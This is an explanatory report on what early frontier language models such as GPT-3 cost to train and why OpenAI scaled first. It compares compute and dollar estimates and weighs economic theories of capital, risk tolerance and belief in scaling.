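# The role of capital and tolerance for financial risk in early frontier model scaling

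## Training a very large language model, and what the first ones cost

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Between 2017 and 2022, the years this report calls "early", a few organisations trained such models at sizes nobody had tried before. The main ones were OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory founded in 2015 as a charity; Google; DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet; Microsoft; and Meta, called Facebook until 2021. Their spending on computing for a single model rose to millions of dollars, and later to tens of millions or more, with no product in sight that would soon earn the money back.

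A frontier model is one whose training used about as much computing as any other at the time of its release. OpenAI was by far the smallest of the organisations in this report when it trained GPT-3, the 2020 frontier model that others then tried to match. It could have gone first for several reasons. An organisation needed money or access to someone else's computers, and it had to be willing to lose its investment. It also needed people who expected larger models to keep becoming more useful, and engineers who could build one. To weigh these explanations, we first need to know the cost, because a loss that would bankrupt one laboratory could be trivial for another. Estimates for GPT-3 range from about $4 million to $130 million, depending on which expenses are counted.

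### What the money buys

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, short strings of characters that are usually a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. Training means having the model predict each next token in a stretch of real text, comparing the prediction with the actual token, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

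Each nudge is simple arithmetic, but training requires so much of it that ordinary processors are far too slow. Developers instead use accelerator chips, which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Most buy or rent graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it rents out but does not sell. GPT-3's parameters fill about 350 gigabytes, and the best Nvidia chip of 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so engineers must split the model across many chips joined by a very fast network. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists 4,096 TPUs for DeepMind's Gopher and 6,144 for Google's PaLM, two models that followed GPT-3. It lists 96 GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers.

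Nearly all of this spending comes before anyone knows how good the model is. The final training run is one long computation that occupies the chips for weeks or months. Engineers can watch the prediction error fall during the run, and by 2020 they had scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller models, that forecast roughly where the error would end up. But they could not tell from the measured or forecast error what the model would be able to do, such as whether it could translate or add after seeing a handful of examples. By the time they could find out, the rent on the chips was a sunk cost.

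*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a mistake that was too expensive to fix. The researchers had meant to remove from the training text any passages that also appeared in the tests they planned to use, but a bug let some through. They noticed only after training the model. Fixing the mistake would have meant training it again, so they kept it, measured how much the overlaps had raised the scores (not much, in most cases), and dropped several tests that the training text contained almost entirely. Two years earlier, OpenAI had trained GPT-1, the first model in the series, in a month on a single machine with eight GPUs, and had listed even that "expensive pre-training step" among the method's drawbacks.

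### Counting the operations

The usual measure of training is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. Compute is the general word for this computing work. A short rule gives the compute of a training run to within about 10%:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Brown and colleagues explain where the six comes from. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the computation in models of this kind.

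For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15E23 (E23 means "times ten to the power of 23"). Using the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion gives the 3.14E23 that OpenAI published. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would take ten years to train GPT-3. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing, money and data behind AI, estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would take some 400 million years to do the roughly 1E26 FLOP used to train some recent models. GPT-3 would take them a little over one million years.

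| Model | Maker | First published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.1 billion | 8.3E19 |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 0.3 billion | 5.3E20 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | no official figure |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3E22 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | no official figure |
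| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1E23 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 5.5E23 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5E24 |

The compute figure for GPT-1 follows from OpenAI's announcement of the model. The figures for BERT, T5 and GPT-3 come from Brown and colleagues, and those for Gopher and PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The dates are publication dates, which can be later than the work itself. DeepMind had Gopher about a year before publishing anything about it.

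Compute rose thirty-thousandfold from GPT-1 to PaLM, in under four years. GPT-3's row matters most for judging who took a risk. GPT-3 had ten times the parameters of any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters at every step) and nearly ten times the compute of T5-11B, which Google had published seven months before. Gopher then used less than twice GPT-3's compute. PaLM used eight times as much as GPT-3, but its developers could already see what GPT-3's increase in scale had achieved.

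### From operations to dollars

OpenAI has not published what GPT-3 cost. The researcher Ben Cottier made a detailed attempt in 2022 to work it out from the outside, with a formula that is worth taking apart because it shows where skill gets into the price. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

total compute cost = Q × P × D × K ÷ U

Q is the compute used in the final training run. P is the list price of one operation, which is a cloud company's hourly rate for a chip divided by the number of operations the chip could perform in an hour at full speed.

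Chips never run at full speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The utilisation, U, is the fraction of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that a team achieves. The highest Cottier knew of was about 0.5, which Google reached with PaLM. A team that gets 0.25 pays for twice as many chip-hours to do the same computation.

D is the fraction of the list price that large customers pay. A one-year commitment to Google's cloud service cut the price by 37%, which makes D 0.63. Cottier assumed a D of 0.3 for an organisation that owns its chips.

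K covers everything apart from the final run: trial models, tests, failed runs and evaluation at the end. If K is 2, the final run took half of the total cost. Cottier gives the hypothetical example of training GPT-3 from scratch in 2022 on Nvidia's A100 chips. At list price and full speed, the operations would cost about $820,000. A top laboratory with its own hardware, a utilisation of 0.5 and a K of 2 could do the whole project for about $1 million. A team of four with a couple of years' combined experience, rented chips, a utilisation of 0.3 and a K of 5 would spend about $8.6 million on the same model.

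So the organisations with the most money also faced the lowest price, partly because they owned the chips and partly because they employed people who knew how to use them efficiently. A dollar bought more training at Google than at a newcomer, and any explanation of early scaling by capital alone has to account for that difference. Cottier calls his model simple and has only about 70% confidence in its conclusions about trading talent for compute, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

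His estimates for two real models follow, with 90% ranges in brackets. OPT-175B was Meta's deliberate copy of GPT-3, two years later.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute for the project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
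| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

The cost ranges for GPT-3 are wide because they rest on so much guesswork, but Meta published the logbook of its training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the logbook to put the run at 793.5 hours and about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. That total falls within the range Cottier gave two years earlier.

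The price of the final training run fell sevenfold in two years, mostly because of better hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which cost about the same to rent as the V100s OpenAI had used and could do up to six times as much work. Meta also had free software for splitting a model across thousands of chips, Megatron-LM from Nvidia and DeepSpeed from Microsoft. Members of OpenAI's GPT-3 team had worked out their own way to split the model and written their own fast routines for the chips.

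The price kept falling. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that, on DeepMind's formula, a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would predict text as well as GPT-3 with a third of the compute. The final run would then cost about $300,000 on the developer's own machines, or a little under $1 million at cloud prices. An organisation that only wanted to match GPT-3 could therefore have waited two and a half years and spent less than a tenth of what OpenAI did.

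### Why other figures for GPT-3 are lower

Many articles give GPT-3's cost as about $4.6 million. The estimate comes from Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, which published it in June 2020, days after the GPT-3 paper. Lambda took the 3.14E23 FLOP, assumed that a V100 would sustain 28 trillion operations a second, and calculated that a single chip would need 355 years. It then multiplied that time by the lowest long-term rental price it could find, about $1.50 an hour.

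Lambda's arithmetic is correct, but its figure covers only what one flawless run would have cost a customer with the best contract on the market. At the same chip speed, Cottier's $12 million works out at about $3.85 per chip-hour, and $4.6 million is just below the range he gave for the final run. More importantly, Lambda's figure leaves out K, so people are wrong to quote it as the cost of developing GPT-3. It excludes the seven smaller versions that OpenAI trained alongside the large one, the trial runs, and anything that failed.

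Another low estimate is harder to dismiss because it comes from Cottier himself. In a 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development, including experiments, at $4 million, a twelfth of the $49 million estimated in 2022. Part of the gap comes from the allowance for experiments. In the later study, they assume that a project needs about 2.2 times the compute of its final run, while the 2022 estimates for GPT-3 imply a factor of 4. The remaining difference, a factor of six or seven, comes from a different definition of cost.

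The 2022 figure is a rent. The 2024 figure is a loss of value. A company that buys chips still has them when the run ends, and they are worth less than before mainly because newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assume that this takes 28% off a chip's value each year, and they charge the training run for its share:

cost of the run ≈ value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

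There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of decline when the run begins. The calculation includes the rest of the server and the network in the chip's value, and adds the cost of electricity.

Which of the two is right depends on whether the company owns or rents its hardware. If GPT-3 had failed, a company that owned the machines and had other work for them the next month would have lost a few million dollars of the hardware's useful life, while a company that rented would have lost the whole rent. Buying the hardware outright takes far more capital than either figure. At the study's prices, one V100 with its share of the server and network cost about $24,000. Training GPT-3 in a month at the speed Lambda assumed would take about 4,300 of them, or about $100 million of equipment. OpenAI did not buy it; Brown and colleagues trained on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.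 For GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the final run by the loss-of-value method and $800 million to buy the hardware. Buying the hardware therefore required about twenty times as much capital as any one run put at risk, which helps explain why the owners of data centres mattered so much to laboratories that had none.

### The trend since 2016

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 on, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the individual costs but barely changed the growth rate, to 2.5 times a year, which is a good reason to trust the growth rate more than any single estimate. They think the estimate for a given model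 can be wrong by a factor of three or four. They could check the method against an independently known cost for only two models, OPT-175B and BLOOM, the latter trained by an international group of researchers with a French public grant. The method underestimated both costs, modestly for BLOOM and by about two-thirds for OPT-175B.

On average, 44% of the cost of a final training run went on accelerator chips, 29% on the rest of the servers, 17% on the network between them and 9% on energy. Cottier and colleagues broke down the full development cost, including staff, of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64% and energy only 2% to 6%. Cottier's figure of $49 million for GPT-3 covers only compute, so the full cost was higher, but it is unclear by how much because nobody can say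 with confidence what a stake in OpenAI was worth in 2020.

As of late 2026, the largest training run on public record is still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5E26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, and 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch puts the cost at $490 million, whether one counts the rent of the chips or their loss of value plus electricity. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a run at that date would have cost about $310 million, so Grok 4 was above the trend. A chart that the writer Dror Poleg draws from Epoch's data up to July 2026 still shows the costliest known run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues had projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. One may well have taken place without becoming public, since developers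 now disclose very little about their largest models.

Not every leading model is among the most expensive to train. According to Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the cost of training its Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, reports that training costs for frontier language models have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and training compute fivefold. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023.

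The cost of the final training run has also become a less reliable measure of what developers spend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on research and training compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, with the extra money going into experiments.

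### How much goes on experiments

There is little evidence of how much compute GPT-3's development took beyond the final training run. The seven smaller versions add up to 14% of the compute of the large one, so the extra was at least that much. Any higher estimate is inferred from other projects. The OPT-175B team put its total at roughly twice the final run, and 63% of the energy used to develop BLOOM went to things other than the largest model. Cottier and colleagues therefore used a multiplier of 2.2, with a range from 1.2 to 4, to estimate total compute from the final run.

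Much better figures exist for recent years, and they are higher. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total spending on this compute was about $5 billion, MiniMax's was $141 million and Z.ai's was $216 million.

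The OpenAI number rests on several assumptions. Epoch AI started from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of that year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, the latter spread over an unstated number of years. Epoch assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion. The cost of the largest final run, GPT-4.5's, is also an estimate, based on a cluster of between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for three to five and a half months. Even if the final runs' true share of spending were double the estimate, four-fifths of the money would still have gone to something other than the models OpenAI released.

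A first mover seems likely to pay for mistakes that followers can avoid. Denain and Wu tested this by checking whether followers put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not. Even the MiniMax result is weaker than it appears, because about 40% of its final-run spending is an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that figure is a lower bound. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right for three data points.

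GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it do not settle the matter either. Cottier's estimates imply that OpenAI's total spending was about four times the cost of its final training run, and Meta's about three and a half times. If these estimates are roughly right, Meta saved money because chips had improved, and hardly at all because OpenAI had built such a model first. Meta did learn from GPT-3 that a model of this size would work, which is valuable to anyone deciding whether to fund one, even if the ratio does not reflect it.

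Applying the 2024 share to GPT-3 probably overstates its total cost. If the $12 million final run was 10% of the total, the total would be $120 million, close to the top of Cottier's range. OpenAI's 2024 research budget paid for many projects at once, while the GPT-3 team was scaling up a method it already had, with almost the same design as GPT-2. However, none of the estimates includes the cost of GPT-1, GPT-2 and the scaling experiments that produced that method.

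### GPT-3 beside other budgets of its time

University researchers could not have afforded to develop GPT-3. In August 2020 the US National Science Foundation announced its first national AI research institutes, each a group of universities with about $20 million to spend over five years. On Cottier's central estimate, the final training run would have taken three years of one institute's entire budget, and the institute could not also have afforded the experiments that came before. BLOOM, the closest publicly funded equivalent to GPT-3, had a computing grant of about €3 million, and its developers trained it in 2022, after prices had fallen.

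OpenAI had no obvious way to pay for GPT-3 from its original income either. Its accounts for 2020 are not public, but its tax return for 2017, when it still relied on donations, shows $7.9 million for cloud computing, about a quarter of that year's total spending. GPT-3's $49 million was more than one and a half times that total. By 2020, Microsoft had promised OpenAI $1 billion, of which GPT-3 would have used about 5%.

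Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $22 billion for 2020, most of it on data centres, servers and offices. That averages about $60 million a day, which is more than Cottier's central estimate of GPT-3's entire compute cost. The top of his range, $130 million, equals a little over two days of that spending.

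## Access to capital, tolerance for risk and belief in scaling

GPT-3 would have been a trivial expense for Alphabet and was a very large one for OpenAI, yet OpenAI went first. Money alone cannot explain that, so the version of the claim worth testing adds a willingness to lose it:

1. Training a frontier model cost more than most organisations could raise.
2. Nobody expected such a model to earn its cost back soon.
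3. So only an organisation with both the money and the willingness to lose it could go first.
4. Organisations that had the money but not the willingness came later.

Budgets and price estimates support the claim about cost for universities and small laboratories, but not for Google, Microsoft or Facebook, which are the rivals that matter. Forecasts written before the training, such as business plans, board papers and projections for investors, would be much better evidence of whether anyone expected revenue than recollections from after the models became famous.

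A single counterexample would refute the claim that only organisations with money and a willingness to risk it could go first. A laboratory that trained on borrowed computers would not automatically qualify, because somebody still stood to lose the money, and we would need to know who. The claim about latecomers is the hardest to test, because outsiders see the same delay whether an organisation feared the loss, expected the model to disappoint, lacked the engineers, or preferred to let somebody else try first. Better evidence would be what latecomers spent on other uncertain projects, what their researchers had previously written about larger models, and how fast they moved after GPT-3 appeared if their finances had not changed.

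### Three factors that are easy to confuse

Access to capital is the ability to obtain money or computers on the scale needed, whether from one's own funds or someone else's. Tolerance for financial risk is the willingness to commit money one may lose entirely. Belief in scaling is the expectation that larger models trained on more data will keep getting better in useful ways.

Three hypothetical cases show how capital, tolerance for risk and belief in scaling differ. The first company has $10 billion in the bank, and its head of research gives a large model a one-in-three chance of paying off twentyfold. The board agrees that these are excellent odds but refuses because a write-off would be embarrassing. Insurance against the loss would change its mind, but more cash would not. In the second case, five researchers would mortgage their houses to train the same model, but the money would cover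 only an afternoon of training, so they need a grant. The third organisation readily accepted a $2 billion loss on self-driving cars, but its scientists think that language models will stop improving at about their present size, so it needs a demonstration that larger models continue to improve.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight gave a similar list of factors that determine the supply of entrepreneurs: ability, willingness, the "power to give satisfactory guarantees", and the coincidence of all three. Knight's entrepreneur promises fixed payments to workers and landlords and keeps the remainder, so someone must be able to make those payments if the venture fails. An entrepreneur without property must persuade an outside party to guarantee them. Knight argued that willingness and guarantees without ability waste resources, and that ability alone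 goes unused. Ability corresponds to the engineering skill that lowered the price of GPT-3 for those who had it. Knight did not list belief separately, for a reason discussed below.

### A bet of $50 million

Suppose a model costs $50 million to train, close to Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3, and has a 10% chance of bringing in $1 billion and a 90% chance of bringing in nothing. These odds and the $1 billion are invented. The expected revenue is $100 million, so the expected net gain is $50 million.

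Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that risky ventures of this sort should go ahead whenever the expected return beats the market rate, "no matter what the variance". That is sound advice for an economy, or for an owner with many other investments, but an organisation that such a venture would bankrupt nine times out of ten has reason to consider the variance.

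Economists often represent such caution by valuing money by its logarithm. Each doubling of wealth then counts as an equal improvement, and losing everything is infinitely bad. With wealth W in millions of dollars, an actor of this kind takes the bet if

0.1 × ln(W + 950) + 0.9 × ln(W − 50) > ln W

The actor's wealth, in millions of dollars, is W + 950 after winning (the $1 billion minus the stake) and W − 50 after losing. The inequality holds if the actor starts with more than about $390 million.

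At that level the bet is only just worth having. If the actor could choose its own stake at the same odds, which offer $19 of profit for every dollar put in, it would stake this fraction of its wealth:

f = 0.1 − 0.9 ÷ 19 = 1/19

The actor would choose to stake exactly $50 million only if its wealth were $950 million, because $50 million is one-nineteenth of that amount. The bet would then be worth about as much to it as a guaranteed gift of $20 million. With wealth of $10 billion, the bet would be worth $46 million, and with $100 billion, almost the full $50 million. A company of Alphabet's size therefore has almost no reason to fear the loss itself.

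The 10% deserves more suspicion than the logarithm. Here is the same bet for actors who hold different opinions of its chances:

| Chance of success, in the actor's opinion | Expected net gain | Wealth above which the actor takes the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | nothing | never takes it |
| 6% | $10 million | about $2.2 billion |
| 10% | $50 million | about $390 million |
| 20% | $150 million | about $118 million |
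| 50% | $450 million | about $53 million |

An actor who sees a 50% chance of success will stake almost everything it owns, while one who sees a 5% chance will refuse the bet however wealthy it is. Belief can therefore substitute for a great deal of capital, so a laboratory's decision to take the bet does not by itself reveal how much was due to wealth and how much to confidence.

These thresholds apply when one actor puts up all the money. Ten investors with $95 million each could instead put in $5 million apiece, the amount each would prefer to bet. A laboratory with little money can therefore make a large bet if it persuades enough other people to share it, so its access to capital depends on what those people believe.

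### How a fund, a charity and a company division see the bet

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* starts from the fact that most new ventures fail completely and a few succeed enormously, and that investors can find out which is which only by investing in stages. Suppose a $50 million project has a one-in-ten chance of returning $1 billion, for an expected gain of $50 million. If the first $5 million paid for trials that showed for certain whether the project would succeed, the expected gain would rise to $90.5 million, and nine times out of ten the fund would lose $5 million instead of $50 million. A training run that gives no useful results until all the money is spent is therefore a poor fit for a venture capital fund, even one with plenty of cash and a high tolerance for risk.

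Tolerance for financial risk here means accepting that the money may be lost, rather than being patient with a project that is already failing. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* that investors who tolerate early failure end up backing less radical projects. In their model, tolerance has a price that rises with how experimental the project is, and the most experimental projects cannot pay it. A fund that is quick to cut its losses may therefore be more willing to start a radical project.

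A charity that lives on donations may not have $50 million. The logarithmic rule would then rule out the bet, but that rule may be wrong for a charity. If a charity needs $1 billion to achieve its purpose and has only $50 million, keeping the money achieves no more than losing it, and a 10% chance is better than none. Arrow thought that research in general needed funders "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", such as governments, universities and private donors. A charity can be such a funder, but it has no profits to offer others who might put up part of the money. OpenAI later changed its legal form so that it could offer investors a capped return.

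A large company seems best placed to make bets of this kind. If it makes twenty independent ones, it spends $1 billion and gets back $2 billion on average. It loses money overall only if all twenty fail, a 12% chance. Arrow observed that a corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue, insures itself, though imperfectly.

But each of the twenty projects has a manager, and on average eighteen of them will fail. Let R be the value of success to a manager and L the loss from failure. The manager will propose the project only if 0.1 × R is greater than 0.9 × L, so the reward has to be more than nine times the penalty. Few salaried jobs offer that ratio. A manager who gets a bonus of one year's pay for success, and loses a promotion worth the same for failure, will turn the project down, and the shareholders will lose an expected $50 million without knowing it. *The Financing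 of R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) describes how managers are more averse to risk than shareholders and avoid research that would make the firm riskier. It suggests stronger long-term incentives. Arrow was less hopeful, because whatever protects managers from the consequences of failure also weakens their incentive to succeed. So a company's top executives can be willing to risk losing money while the managers two levels below, who have to put their names to the request, are not.

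Arrow also gave a reason for a dominant company not to invent a new product even if its managers are willing to take risks. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year from an old product and would earn $12 billion from a new one that replaces it. Inventing the new product would add only $2 billion a year to its earnings, while a newcomer would gain the whole $12 billion. In this proof, Arrow assumed that only the dominant company can invent. If a newcomer can too, the company could lose the old $10 billion whatever it does, so it has much less reason to hold off.

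### The price of other people's money

An organisation without its own funds has to convince investors who know less about its work than it does. Hall and Lerner's survey of the evidence describes a gap between the return that inventors require on their own money and the return that outsiders demand for the same project. Outsiders cannot easily tell good research from bad, so they charge a premium on all of it, just as used-car buyers offer less for every car because some are defective. The inventor could close the gap by explaining the idea in full, but rivals would then learn it too. Research also provides little security for investors, because half or more of the spending typically goes on the salaries of scientists and engineers, whose knowledge leaves the firm when they do. Rented computing is no better as security, since investors cannot recover computing time that has already been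 used.

The evidence fits this theory better for small firms than for large ones. Hall and Lerner conclude that small and new innovative firms pay a high price for capital, and that venture capital only partly solves this problem. The evidence for large firms is mixed, though they clearly prefer to fund research from their own earnings. These findings favour Google over OpenAI, which makes it harder to explain why OpenAI went first.

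A laboratory that wants to keep scaling also has to raise money more than once. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) defines financing risk as the danger that later investors refuse to fund a firm even though its project is as good as before. In the paper's model, a firm pays to try to clear a hurdle. The firm may fail for good, find a buyer, or get an inconclusive result and need the same sum to try again. Buyers pay less in bad times because a firm that cannot raise money has no alternative to selling.

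In the values they use for their charts, read as millions of dollars, each attempt costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of a sale and a 20% chance of outright failure. A sale brings $300 million in good times and $100 million in bad times. Good and bad times each have an 80% chance of continuing into the next period, and investors require a 10% return. If funding were always available, the project would be worth $50 million after costs. When funding might become unavailable, it is worth about $23 million in good times and minus $35 million in bad times. Investors who refuse to fund it in bad times are acting rationally, because each correctly expects the next one to refuse too.

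A somewhat richer backer does not solve this. An investor with enough money for two attempts will find the second as unattractive as everyone else does if it comes up in a bad market. Without a binding promise of funding, the firm is safe only if its backer can pay for attempts indefinitely from the return on its wealth. If attempts cost $5 million a period and the return is 10%, the backer needs $50 million. At the same rate, a laboratory spending $50 million a year would need a backer with $500 million to devote to it. A binding promise also works, but the investor then gives up the right to stop when the results are poor. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that this right is worth most in the most innovative projects, which therefore suffer most from financing risk. Access to capital for scaling therefore means something closer to a dependable income, which Google had and OpenAI lacked, than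 to a large cash balance.

### Letting somebody else find out

An organisation with capital, tolerance for risk and belief in scaling might still wait to invest. In most investments, according to the economist Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, the firm cannot get its money back but can delay spending it until it knows more. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a general theory of investment on these two facts. A firm that invests today gives up the option to wait, which has value. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, Pindyck (2005) counts the loss of this option as a cost of investing, in addition to the money spent.

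The $50 million bet shows how large the cost can be. Suppose a rival will take the bet first, and its result will show whether the idea works. A company that waits spends its $50 million only if the rival succeeds. If the latecomer can still win a prize of $Z million, its expected gain is 0.1 × (Z − 50) million dollars. This is more than the $50 million expected from going first if Z is above 550, a little over half the original prize. The latecomer gains even more if computing gets cheaper in the meantime, as it did between 2020 and 2022.

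Copying an invention is usually expensive. Hall and Lerner report surveys of manufacturers in which imitation cost as much as 50% to 75% of what the original invention did. But on Cottier's central estimates, the computing for Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about 12% of what it did for the original, mainly because of better chips. Anyone who foresaw such a drop had a good reason to let OpenAI go first. The argument about capital and willingness has a real weakness because it doesn't account for companies that waited for this reason.

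Going first is profitable if the leader can keep the number of competitors small. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains how this can happen. In some industries, the cost of entry is roughly the price of a factory, and a growing market makes room for more factories. In others, customers will pay for quality, and firms can raise quality by spending more on research or advertising. As such a market grows, the leading firms spend more, rivals must spend more to keep up, and a few firms continue to dominate however large the market becomes. Training compute looks like this kind of quality spending. If so, the price of a place at the frontier depends on what rivals are spending and was lowest at the beginning. A shortage of capital should then be a weaker explanation for who was at the frontier in 2020, when the leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, than in later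 years. Sutton's theory also doesn't predict which firm moves first.

### "The courage of their convictions"

The strongest case against the capital explanation is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen published within months of GPT-3's release. Branwen argued that the cost of training large models was trivial compared with the budgets of science, business or the military. He estimated that a model with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, and that one a hundred times GPT-3's size would cost no more than a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. DeepMind had already spent on this scale. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself Go, took about half as much compute as GPT-3.

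Branwen wrote that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, and lacked only "the courage of their convictions". Google's researchers were too practical to gamble on an esoteric idea. DeepMind expected to build intelligence by inventing one component after another, scaling up each component once it worked. OpenAI thought intelligence would come mostly from making models larger. Branwen quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, as saying that once there was enough data and compute, the missing ingredient was conviction that the existing methods would work.

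As evidence, Branwen noted that 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had published a dense model even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because companies do not announce every model they train. DeepMind, for instance, kept quiet about Gopher for about a year. Branwen also wrongly thought an arms race was unlikely, but the speed of the change supports Branwen's diagnosis. Alphabet was not noticeably richer at the end of 2020 than at the start, but it had by then seen GPT-3's results.

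Tolerance for risk still matters in Branwen's account, alongside capital and belief. Scaling needed "more compute & data than anyone was willing to risk", until a few believers got hold of a few million dollars' worth of computing. Branwen also describes OpenAI's decision as a startup-like bet. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to regret if it lost. On this account, OpenAI was in the same position as the charity that needs $1 billion and has $50 million.

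### Is conviction just another name for tolerance?

A defender of the risk explanation can go further and deny that conviction is a rival explanation. This defence rests on Knight's distinction between risk, where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, as an insurer knows how many houses burn down, and uncertainty, where the case is too nearly unique to belong to such a group. Knight's example of a manufacturer deciding whether to commit heavily to a bigger factory is close to the decision over GPT-3. The manufacturer makes an estimate, then judges how far to trust it. Knight insisted that the manufacturer's decision depends as much on that trust as on how favourable the estimate is.

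Nobody in 2019 could look up how often tenfold increases in model size had paid off. The 10% in the worked bet is therefore an opinion, and acting on it requires trusting it. Knight wrote that confidence and venturesomeness are "little more than phases of the same faculty", which is why belief is missing from that list of what an entrepreneur needs. On this view, Branwen's complaint that Google lacked conviction is partly a complaint that it lacked tolerance for risk.

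If betting on scaling counts as proof of risk tolerance, the claim that tolerant organisations went first becomes true by definition. Knight offers a way to avoid this circularity by treating confidence and venturesomeness as "separable in thought". An earlier chapter distinguishes how sure people feel of their judgement from how they feel about taking a chance at that level of confidence. Some will hardly act without certainty, while others seem to enjoy uncertainty.

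An organisation's decision about whether to train a large model is not enough to show whether it avoids risk in general or only doubts scaling. An organisation that avoids risk should also avoid other large, uncertain projects, be more willing to train the model if someone offers to share the loss, and move slowly even after good results. One that only doubts scaling may take large risks elsewhere, should care less about sharing the loss, and should move quickly once someone shows that scaling works.

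By these tests, DeepMind appears to have doubted that scaling would work. It had spent heavily on Go with no prospect of revenue, and it trained a model larger than GPT-3 within about a year. DeepMind had good reason to expect further success in Go because its earlier programs had already beaten champions, but that difference also concerns belief. Given Alphabet's wealth, the most likely explanations for DeepMind not making the bet sooner are that it thought the odds were poor, its managers had more to lose than to gain, or it was content to wait.

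OpenAI's reasoning is harder to infer. Its decision to train GPT-3 is consistent with either great confidence or having so little to lose that moderate odds were enough. Either way, it needed outside capital to act. The claim therefore explains something, but less than its four steps suggest. Capital and tolerance for risk can explain how a small laboratory made such a bet, while its rich rivals' hesitation had more to do with what they believed and what their managers stood to lose.

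## How scaling laws made the technical risk easier to judge

Laboratories could partly test their belief in scaling before paying for a large model. They could train a series of small models, plot their errors, and extend the line to predict the larger model's error. This helped them judge the technical risk that the model would not work as well as hoped, but it helped much less with the commercial risk that a working model would never earn back its cost.

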